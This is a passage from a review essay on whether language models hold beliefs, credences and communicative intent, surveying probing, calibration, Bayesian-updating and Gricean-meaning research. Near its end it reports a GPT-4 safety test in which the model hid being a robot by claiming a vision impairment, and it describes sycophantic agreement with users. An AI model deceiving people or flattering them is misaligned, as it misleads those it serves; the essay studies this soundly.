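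### Four conditions for a belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works with language models, which can't receive a payment and may not care about one. But researchers can inspect and change a model's activations, which they can't easily do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief.

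| Condition | What it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about facts that the model should know. | True beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. |
| Coherence | It stays consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of claims. | Otherwise there is no single view to attribute to the model. |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for different subjects. | Researchers can then read beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves. |
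| Use | The model relies on it, as one would on a belief, to produce its output. | Beliefs guide what a believer does. |

The accuracy requirement applies only to easy, settled facts, just as someone interpreting a foreign speaker starts with remarks about chairs and rain, not monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model that has read much of the internet.

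To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher can change the representation and watch the output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If the researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using the representation. This is difficult because a belief can affect behaviour in many ways. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things.

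The assent ratio meets the uniformity condition because the same question works for any proposition. The use condition is harder to meet, because the model computes the probability of "yes" at the end, so this number can't guide the computation that produces it. At best, the ratio reflects some earlier state that also affects other outputs.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, looked for such a state with linear probes on embeddings and on single attention heads, which operate in parallel within each layer. In large models, the probes separated true statements from false ones well, and shifting activations along the probes' learned directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Training a probe on varied data gave a consistent truth direction across topics.

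This is some of the best evidence that models have belief-like states, particularly because it includes interventions. The evidence that models represent truth the same way across subjects is weaker, since a probe trained on many subjects may find a direction that works for all of them even if the model treats each subject separately. Ying and colleagues found that directions for particular kinds of truth affected a model's answers more usefully than a general direction did. Neither experiment shows that the probability of "yes" accurately reflects the state the probes found.

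### Do the credences fit together?

Nothing in the assent definition forces a model's credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues regard this as a requirement of rationality, which a believer can violate. They defend it with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, which uses the Brier score. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in p and 0.4 in not-p. Changing these to 0.7 and 0.3 improves the score whatever the truth is:

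| Credences in p and not-p | Total penalty if p is true | Total penalty if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Joyce proved that for every set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are. This argument matters only to a believer that aims at the truth, so Hofweber and colleagues apply it to models post-trained for truthfulness rather than to base models. A base model trained on many contradictory texts might be right to give two contradictory claims probabilities above 0.5 each, because its task is to predict text.

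Even in a chat model, contradictory answers can come from a failure of rationality or from faithful learning of contradictory text. To tell these apart, Hofweber and colleagues describe training a new model on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities tracked that amount. They think this largely supports the idea that coherence norms have some effect, but a system that merely predicted text well would show the same pattern.

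In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested the coherence of existing models. Their main experiments used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and three measures of confidence: a number the model wrote, the share of 16 sampled answers with the same meaning, and the probability of "True" divided by the total probability of "True" and "False". The third is nearly the assent ratio. Their measure of calibration error is similar to ECE but gives more weight to large gaps.

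| Measure | Calibration error | AUROC | Average deviation of the total from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.778 | 0.559 | 5.055 |
| "True" against "False" | 0.700 | 0.596 | 4.132 |
| Share of sampled answers | 0.251 | 0.825 | 0 |

The last column shows the model's total confidence, which should be 1, across all the different answers it gave to one question. Shares of a sample always add up to 1, so their perfect result here is uninformative. The "True" probabilities were close to 1 for many answers, even when the answers contradicted one another. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a milder version of this inconsistency on multiple-choice questions.

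This is the study's most damaging result for the assent account. Hofweber and colleagues could say that the model has credences but is very irrational. But Herrmann and Levinstein require some coherence before it makes sense to speak of beliefs at all, and a total of about 5 is far from coherent.

Matta and colleagues used the sampled shares to measure the model's confidence on two-step questions, such as who is married to the director of a certain film. They compared its confidence on the full question with its confidence after they had supplied the correct answer to the first step. The second version should be easier, but the model was less confident on it 31.0% of the time. In five other models, tested on far fewer questions, the rate ranged from about 14% to 40%.

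They treat every such case as incoherent, which goes too far. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Ann directed the film and knows the name of Ann's husband. If it then learns that the director was Beth, and it knows nothing about Beth's marriage, even a perfectly coherent believer in its place would become less confident about who the director's husband is. The comparison reveals incoherence only if the model had the right director in mind. With 16 samples, some of the differences must also be noise. Matta and colleagues also point out that sampled shares may not express a credence, so a violation can come from the measure rather than the model's beliefs.

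Rewording a question is a cleaner test because the evidence stays the same. Paraphrasing changed the Qwen model's sampled confidence by 0.163 on average. The two other measures hardly changed, but only because they were nearly always close to their maximum.

### Does confidence guide what a model does?

A credence should affect decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied the decision whether to answer a question. They turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test and first made GPT-4o answer 1,000 questions, of which it got 63.7% right. They measured its confidence as the probability of its chosen option, corrected with a temperature of 4.1.

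They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, and each further 10 points of confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant documents. Still, it explained less than half of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions.

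To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues computed the difference between Gemma 3 27B's average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model responded to 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of them with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% across that range, so the push mainly changed whether the model answered.

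The result is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers defined high and low confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Their push may therefore have changed the tendency to abstain directly, rather than through any estimate of being right. Their finding that 67% of the effect passed through a shift of probability from abstaining to answering has the same problem, since that shift is very close to the decision itself. GPT-4o's first-round confidence avoids this problem, because the researchers measured it when the model had no option to abstain, but it provides only correlational evidence.

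In a final test, the researchers instructed each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. Both the threshold and the first-round confidence strongly affected abstention. The instruction's original wording had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

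The most useful finding for the assent account is that, in all four models, the confidence a model stated in words helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for its token probabilities. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and activations just before the answer contained more information than either. If the state that guides decisions to abstain is a credence, token probabilities capture it only partly.

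### One belief behind many answers

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, it doesn't matter where in the model a belief is, or whether any one probability equals it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turns this idea into a test of whether a single number, z, can explain a model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

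The study used 500 cases from each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked for a judgement of probability (one of them as a number), and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

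For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

probability of acting = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β·log(z / (1 − z)))))

where z is the degree of belief, and α and β are fixed for each prompt. With β at 4 and α at 2.77, the model is equally likely to act or not at a belief of one third. At a belief of 0.5 it acts 94% of the time, and at 0.2 only 6%. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

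This worked well for the most capable models. Given two cases with different outcomes, the predictions put them in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

The researchers then inferred z from a single answer, the probability that the model wrote as a number. In the best models, predictions from this z improved on guessing by over 90% as much as predictions from z inferred from all the other answers, so one direct question can reveal most of what those answers reveal about such a belief.

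The same decision can also be posed in different forms. Acting when the probability is above one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined closely, used nearly the right threshold in all three forms. Weaker models often required more confidence to accept a bet. Their answers still varied with z, but they didn't apply the stated rule consistently.

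These results strengthen the case that capable models have something like credences, which Keeling and Street thought plausible but unproven in 2024. They give less support to the assent formula, because the model wrote out the number that worked so well, and Smolin and Wilder didn't compare it with the probability of "yes". They accept that a sceptic could agree with every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything. A simple formula for kidney disease risk, combined with fixed thresholds, would pass the same test in that area.

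It is also unclear whose belief z is. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 gave different probabilities when they reasoned about the same case several times. About half of the variation within a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. A credence may therefore belong to a particular run of a model as much as to the model itself. An assent ratio computed before the reasoning can also differ from one computed after it.

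### Equal predictions, different beliefs

Beliefs should change with evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in a claim and then learns something that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' theorem requires a new credence of 0.75. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* (2025) introduced a measure of how closely models follow this rule when the prompt contains evidence. Among the base models it tested, which came from five families, the larger and more capable ones were more consistent with the theorem.

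Hofweber and colleagues deny that these models have beliefs. They could reply that a good predictor of text will imitate people who reason well without being held to a standard of truth. But if coherent revision is a sign of belief, that sign appears before anyone rewards the model for being truthful. They also doubted that Bayesian updating applies to current models, because they saw no clear sense in which a model has evidence, but experiments that put evidence in the prompt provide one.

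Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses to show that a single credence doesn't capture how much a belief will change with new evidence. Someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses should expect heads next with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the belief's content. They define the belief's weight as the number of new tosses that would count as much as the current prediction.

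To measure the weight, they added new tosses to the prompt and compared how much the old and new evidence affected the answer. The weight is m·a/S, where m is the number of new tosses, a is the effect of the old proportion of heads, and S is the effect of the new proportion. For example, if there are 16 new tosses and the old proportion has twice the effect of the new one, the weight is 32.

The researchers tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each prompt contained either a written record of 64 coin tosses or a summary giving the counts of heads and tails, which should lead to the same belief. In six of the models, they compared records and summaries that produced estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times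 as far after a record as after a summary. The estimate moved equally far after both only in Qwen3-32B, and only when the researchers asked for the chance of heads on the next toss. The table shows the measured weight of the 64 tosses in four of the models, which should be 64 in every case.

| Model | Heads in next 100 tosses: record | Heads in next 100 tosses: summary | Chance of heads next: record | Chance of heads next: summary |
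|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

This undermines one part of the assent account, Hofweber and colleagues' expectation that a credence closer to 1 will be harder to give up when new evidence arrives. Even an ideal observer need not meet this expectation, as the two coins at 0.5 show, but an ideal observer's weight at least depends on the amount of evidence. In these models, the weight also depended on how the prompt presented the evidence and which question the researchers asked.

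Two ways of reading token probabilities differed even in content. Li and colleagues measured the probability of "heads" as the next outcome in the sequence, and also an estimate based on the probabilities of the numbers from 0 to 100 as the answer to a question. In Llama 3.1 8B, a change of 10 percentage points in the recorded share of heads moved the sequence probability by about 7 points, but moved the estimate of heads in the next 100 tosses by only 0.2. When the prompt stated a rate instead, the estimate changed with that rate and the sequence probability hardly changed. Asking whether the coin favours heads would be a third reading, and the assent formula gives no reason to treat that one as the model's real credence.

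Li and colleagues suggest that the models work out each answer afresh from the text, without keeping a count of the evidence. Results with written reasoning support this explanation. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new tosses, and 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count.

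## Token probabilities as evidence of what a speaker means

Communicative intent, what a speaker wants to get across to an audience, could show up in a model's probabilities in two ways. The intentions of the people who wrote the training text influenced their choice of words, so a model that predicts those words well may have learned something about those intentions. The model might also have intentions of its own. These possibilities are separate, because a model could represent the writers' intentions without having any itself.

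### Message and wording

Writers choose a message and then put it into words, and both steps affect how often a sentence appears. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, express this as a formula for the probability of a sentence s:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here m is the message and g records whether the writer expresses it grammatically. The sum covers every message and both values of g. Hu and colleagues assume that errors are rare, that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, and that most ungrammatical sentences differ from a grammatical one by a single small error. Under these assumptions, a grammatical sentence is roughly as probable as its message, while an ungrammatical sentence has a small fraction of the probability of the messages the writer could have been trying to express.

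One of their examples is about moons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of a billion sentences, 1,000 are meant to say that the moon emerges and only one is meant to say that several moons do. Writers make an error 2% of the time, and each message has ten possible errors, all equally likely.

| Sentence | Grammatical? | Expected number per billion sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | Yes | 980 |
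| The moon emerge | No | 2 |
| The moons emerge | Yes | 1 |

The first two sentences have nearly the same message, so the large gap in probability between them reflects grammar. Linguists call such sentences a minimal pair. The last two differ by a single letter, but the ungrammatical one is more frequent because people write more often about one moon than about several. GPT-2 also gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". Similarly, a model could give a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself" and still have learned the grammar, because "he" is a far more common subject than "Cordelia".

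Hu and colleagues tested the formula's predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two base models for each language. As predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and this correlation was generally weaker when their meanings differed more. The difference in log-probability within a pair also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people rated the sentences. In English, this second correlation was also weaker when the meanings differed more, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern.

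The English models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the English sentences instead of comparing them in pairs, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences much less well. None of the five scores they tried, some of which corrected for length or word frequency, had an AUROC above 0.75. Critics such as Leivada and colleagues see this overlap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as a reason not to use probability to measure grammatical knowledge. But the formula predicts the overlap, because unpaired sentences can have very different messages.

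Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that models nearly always write grammatical sentences when the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap so much. The explanation may be that how often a model writes an ungrammatical sentence depends on the total probability of all such sentences, while the AUROC compares individual sentences. In the invented example, only 2% of all sentences contain an error, even though one of the ungrammatical sentences is more common than a grammatical one.

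A sentence's probability therefore reflects both what writers want to say and how they word it. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers must compare sentences that express the same message. Comparing two different messages in equally natural wording shows which one writers express more often. Because of reporting bias, that message may not be the one that is more often true.

### What writers leave unsaid

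Writers' aims also affect which sentences follow one another. After "I have two cats", few people add "I don't have a cat", which would contradict it, or "I have a cat", which would tell the reader nothing new. "One is orange" is a much more natural continuation. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, used this pattern to recover entailment from probabilities alone. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true.

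Their proof assumes that the training text comes from what they call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation try to be informative without saying more than they need to. The probability that such a speaker with beliefs w produces a text z is

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α · information(z) − cost(z))

The information is how much the text helps a listener work out w, the cost could simply be the text's length, and α sets the balance between them. If x entails y, then y adds no information after x. The chance that the speaker adds y, compared with the chance of stopping, then depends only on the cost of y. Saying y twice is just as uninformative, so it provides a baseline. Merrill and colleagues prove that x entails y exactly when

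p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the text stops. The table applies this test to the cats in both directions, with invented probabilities for what comes after the first sentence.

| Question | Adding the second sentence ÷ stopping | Repeating the second sentence ÷ stopping after it |
|---|---|---|
| Does "I have two cats" entail "I have a cat"? | 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.0002 / 0.2 = 0.001 |
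| Does "I have a cat" entail "I have two cats"? | 0.004 / 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001 |

In the first row the ratios are equal, so the test indicates an entailment. In the second, the speaker is 20 times as likely to add "I have two cats" as the baseline predicts, because the listener doesn't already know the number. Researchers usually divide the first ratio by the second and take the logarithm, giving a score of 0 for the first row and 3.0 for the second.

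The test uses very rare texts, so it needs accurate estimates of small probabilities. Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating these by counting would require a corpus of about 10 billion sentences to test pairs of four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would require about 10 million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of a text it has never seen, but ordinary training does little to make those estimates accurate for something as unusual as the same sentence twice in a row.

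In a simulation with three possible worlds and seven utterances, entailed pairs had scores much closer to 0 on average than other pairs did. A model that predicted each word from the two before it separated the two groups better than raw counts did. A later erratum added that the score can also be near 0 when y almost contradicts x.

### Why the test runs backwards

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real language models from six families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score distinguished entailed pairs from the others better than chance or a comparison based on length, but entailed pairs tended to have higher scores, where the theory predicts lower ones. Models that predicted text more accurately generally showed this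 reversed pattern more strongly. Smaller artificial sets gave mixed results, and the predicted direction worked better for sentences that differed in "and" and "or".

To test whether people avoid redundancy, the researchers looked for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. After removing mistakes by hand, they found that such sentences made up from 0.24% of the Wikipedia sample to 1.88% of the news sample. By a rough calculation, a speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce one at most about once in 22,000 sentences, or 0.005% of the time.

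About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier point, often for emphasis. One reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer and then stressed that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% or so were summaries or conclusions. For example, a reviewer described in detail what was wrong with the oysters and closed by saying they were disappointing.

The reversal is probably not caused by careful speakers repeating important things in case the listener missed them. Merrill and colleagues worked out what the test should look like for such speakers. If the first sentence appears several times, the listener has almost certainly understood it, so the original direction should return, but it did not.

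Their preferred explanation is that a good argument makes its conclusion easier to state and to follow. The cost of y then depends on what came before, and the score becomes

score = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

where E is the original measure of entailment and Δ(x, y) is how much x lowers the cost of saying y. Premises often lower the cost of a conclusion that they entail, so a large Δ could push the scores of entailed pairs above the rest. This is still a sketch. It doesn't predict which constructions keep the original direction, and Merrill and colleagues accept that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also produce the reversal. Language models tend to copy earlier text, for example, so they may overestimate how often people say the same thing twice.

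These experiments suggest that token probabilities carry some traces of writers' intentions. The traces reveal something about entailment even without any labels in the training text. But someone who interpreted them using a plausible theory of what writers want would have got the relationship between probability and entailment backwards.

### What it takes to mean something

For a model to have intentions of its own, something more is necessary. Grice's definition of speaker meaning is the usual standard. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, break it down into three intentions that a speaker has when telling someone something:

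1. The speaker intends the hearer to form a belief.
2. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise this intention.
3. The speaker intends the hearer to form the belief partly because of that recognition.

Suppose a host wants a guest to learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia and secretly leaves an atlas open at the right page. The host has the first intention but not the second, and hasn't told the guest anything. If the host openly points to the page, the guest recognises the intention but may believe the atlas rather than the host, so the third intention is missing. A host who says "The capital is Canberra" normally has all three.

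None of these conditions depends on how predictable the words are. People often say "How are you?" without wanting to know, and a neighbour who shouts "There's a goat on your roof" means it, although hardly anyone would have predicted the sentence. So a high token probability doesn't measure intent, even in human speech. It could still be evidence of intent in a model if something in the model both resembles an intention and makes certain words more probable. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether models contain anything like this.

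### Only the form of language

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that understanding language means connecting words to communicative intents, or at least to conventional meanings, and that neither appears explicitly in the text a model learns from. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's conversation and learns to continue it convincingly. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) summarise the problem in *Meaning without reference in large language models*: if the octopus suddenly had to pick out a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" would not help.

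*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) denies that the octopus thought experiment proves models can't understand language, but agrees that they lack agency. A language model produces text only when someone prompts it, so the intent usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt. The paper also doubts that speakers always know their own intents, and warns against picturing a little person inside the speaker who has the intent and then puts it into words.

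If Bender and Koller are right, a high token probability shows only that a word is common in similar contexts, and the model means none of the answers sampled from it. The work on entailment weakens one part of their argument by showing how writers' habits can put information about meaning into the probabilities. It doesn't weaken their claim that models lack intent, because the intentions in Merrill and colleagues' proof all belong to the people who wrote the text.

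### The intentions of an imitated writer

A model might still represent those people's intentions and use them to choose its words. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that current models sometimes do this. He illustrates the idea with an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of claims, type B authors another, and type O authors both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article lists ten claims that its single author believes, but doesn't state the author's type.

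Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted a type B author, and 36% fitted only type O. After five claims, a probe on the network's activations identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, 89% of its output fitted type A.

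A calculation shows what token probabilities mean in this setting. Suppose that the three types are equally common and that A's and B's lists are equally long and don't overlap. By Bayes' rule, an ideal predictor that has so far read only claims from A's list should assign these probabilities:

| Claims from A's list so far | Author is type A | Next claim is from A's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
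| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

If the network writes the article itself, the first claim is a random draw. If that draw had come from B's list, the network would probably have continued with B's claims and given them equally high probabilities. Andreas makes the same point about real models, which start with no fixed set of beliefs and pick up a speaker's traits one sampled token at a time. A probability of 0.98 late in a text can therefore show that a word fits the imagined writer very well without showing that anyone chose that writer in advance. The same is true of a high probability for "Sydney" when a chatbot plays a pupil who is bad at geography.

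Andreas also describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One neuron's activation predicted whether a film review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews, so the representation of the writer's attitude affected the output.

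Newer models also represent the intentions of the people who write to them. For *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages in a pair ended identically, but an earlier remark showed that one sender wanted recognition and the other wanted criticism. In six models from four families, a probe distinguished the two intents perfectly, even when the earlier remark was worded in a way the probe had not seen in training. A classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. Probes were 99% accurate on the base versions of two of the models, so chat training did not create the representation.

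The models didn't always act on this information. Qwen2.5 3B offered unwanted feedback in 35% of its replies to people who wanted recognition. When Kwon pushed the model's activations in a direction closely related to the one the probe used, that share fell to 2%, but a push that strong could also override an explicit request for feedback. Three of the six models rarely made this mistake even without the push. For the others, someone who judged from the replies alone would have concluded that the model had missed the sender's intent, although its activations contained information about it.

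These experiments support Andreas's claim that models represent other people's intentions, but they don't show that a model has intentions in Grice's sense. Andreas says the encyclopedia network as a whole is not an agent with communicative intent, because it doesn't even express consistent beliefs from one sample to the next.

### Intent in internal states

Piantadosi and Hill go further and attribute a kind of intent to the model itself. They think it differs from an autocompleting parrot because rich internal states cause its output, and they distinguish two kinds of intent that such states might support. A sentence has semantic intent if it comes from an internal representation of its meaning. They believe language models meet this condition because the models work by turning internal states into language. Pragmatic intent concerns what a speaker is trying to achieve, so it requires some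 planning. They think large models probably plan implicitly, less explicitly and skilfully than people do.

Semantic intent is much easier to have than Grice's three intentions, because it doesn't involve an audience. The probability of a single string is a poor guide to semantic intent, because one internal representation can lead to many wordings. Semantic confidence is a better guide because it counts those wordings together.

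Random sampling is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model intends what it says. Suppose a model's final embedding gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, and "Sydney" is sampled. The same internal state would have produced "Canberra" with a different random number, so it can't be an intention to say "Sydney" in particular. Sampling also happens in software separate from the neural network, and the network receives the result only as part of the input for the next token.

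Chance alone doesn't rule out intent, though. Someone who can't decide between two restaurants might toss a coin and then sincerely recommend the winner. The intention forms after the toss and guides what the person says next. A model could do something similar if processing the "Sydney" it had just produced put it into a state that shaped the rest of the answer. Evidence of that intention would come from the model's activations after sampling and from what it writes next. The 0.3 probability wouldn't measure how firmly the model meant it.

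The same problem arises with an ambiguous sentence, even when there are no answers to choose between. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that writes of a retiring chief executive, "She left the company in a strong position." Either the company or the executive could be in the strong position. Both readings use the same tokens, so the sentence's probability can't show which one the model meant, if it meant either. The probabilities of possible next sentences might help. If sentences about the company's healthy finances are far more probable than sentences about her job offers, the model in effect favours the reading about the company. If the two are equally probable, there may be no fact about which reading it meant until it writes more.

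The intention merely to refer to something may be easier to have. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) describes a lightweight, unconscious intention, that young children have but ants lack, to use words as one's language community does. The paper leaves open whether language models have this intention, but warns against holding them to a higher standard than children.

### Meaningful words without a speaker who means them

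The debate so far has linked two questions that Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, want to keep apart. When a chatbot writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence may be meaningful and true even if the chatbot doesn't mean anything by it. They start from three claims that can't all be correct:

- Chatbots' sentences are meaningful.
- Sentences are meaningful only if the speaker has communicative intentions.
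- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Bender and her colleagues reject the first claim and say the apparent meaning of a model's text is the reader's illusion. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third, and consider ChatGPT a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject the second. They object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what communicative intentions would be in such a system, or where Grice went wrong.

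Stone and Stojnić's main evidence comes from human mistakes. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by accident. The sentence still has a meaning, and is false, even though the speaker never intended to say it. Likewise, a doctor may accidentally send a nurse a text about "the test at 4pm" that was for the doctor's child. A nurse who then tests a patient has followed the words correctly, even though the doctor meant something else. They conclude that words get their meaning from their history and the conventions of a language. A model that has learned those words from text can produce them with their ordinary meanings, much as a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules.

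Stone and Stojnić still think there are good reasons to believe that chatbots lack communicative intentions. Reward-based training scores texts, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will consistently prefer texts that express a particular claim. In their example, a user who leans towards P asks a sycophantic chatbot whether P or Q is right. The chatbot answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because its training favoured the word "yes". The ratings also come from people other than the current user, and they measure how good a reply is rather than whether a listener has recognised an intention.

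This is a good argument against inferring intent from the reward alone, but a weaker one against models having intent at all, because the goal of training doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about beliefs.

If Stone and Stojnić are right about sentences, the conventions of English determine what a model's sentence means, and token probabilities affect only which sentence is sampled. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has the same meaning, and is equally false, whether "Sydney" had a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. A reader can therefore judge a chatbot's statement true or false, like any other statement, without knowing what the chatbot intended.

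Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reaches a similar conclusion by applying theories of how words, rather than thoughts, get their meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't justify attributing mental states to the models.

### Goals as a limited kind of intent

There can be intermediate cases between full speaker meaning and none. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, people's communicative intentions are fairly definite and stable, and they fit with the speaker's other aims. For example, a lecturer intends to explain an objection to utilitarianism as part of a larger intention to teach. A language model, by contrast, may describe birds accurately when playing a scientist, then say they are robots when playing a conspiracy theorist. It can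 also give different answers to the same prompt on different trials.

That essay also says that models can't plan or pursue goals over long periods. This was a reasonable view in January 2024, but it no longer fits models that work as agents for hours on a single task. The essay's point about changing roles fits current models better.

The essay allows that goal-directed behaviour can amount to something like intent. Its example is a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was one and "make up an excuse". It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. People had given GPT-4 the goal, and this is a single anecdote about a system that outsiders couldn't examine. Still, the lie served a purpose, and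 its success depended on what the worker would believe.

Token probability would be a poor measure of this kind of intent, because one purpose can lead to many different sentences. Suppose someone repeated the test 100 times, with these invented results:

| Reply | Number of runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a vision impairment | 40 | Hide that it is a robot |
| Claims that the screen is broken | 30 | Hide that it is a robot |
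| Changes the subject | 20 | Hide that it is a robot |
| Admits that it is a robot | 10 | Answer honestly |

No single reply appears in more than 40% of the runs, but the replies in 90% of the runs have the same purpose. Grouping answers by purpose extends the idea behind semantic confidence, which groups them by meaning. On this view, a model can sample one of several likely replies and still mean it, because the replies are different ways of doing the same thing. If the runs split evenly between hiding the truth and admitting it, we would have much less reason to attribute either intent to the model in general, though it might still pursue one consistently within a single run.

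Williams and Bayne defend another intermediate position, that chatbots produce "proto-assertions", as do children who are still learning to assert things. Chatbots can defend what they have said, give reasons for it and take it back, as speakers who make assertions do. But it is doubtful that they have the necessary beliefs and intentions or keep track of what their listeners think. Butlin and Viebahn add that a speaker who asserts something must have something to lose by being wrong. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints responds to criticism, but losing people's trust isn't bad for the thermometer.

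A researcher could look for Grice's second and third intentions with a kind of minimal pair, keeping the request the same and changing only what the listener knows. If the worker already knew that GPT-4 was a program, an excuse would be pointless, and a model that took account of the worker's beliefs should rarely give one. A large shift in the probability of making an excuse would be better evidence of intent than a high probability in either version alone. It would still not show whose intent it was, since a model only imitating a deceptive writer should produce the same shift.

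## Asking models to report their own probabilities

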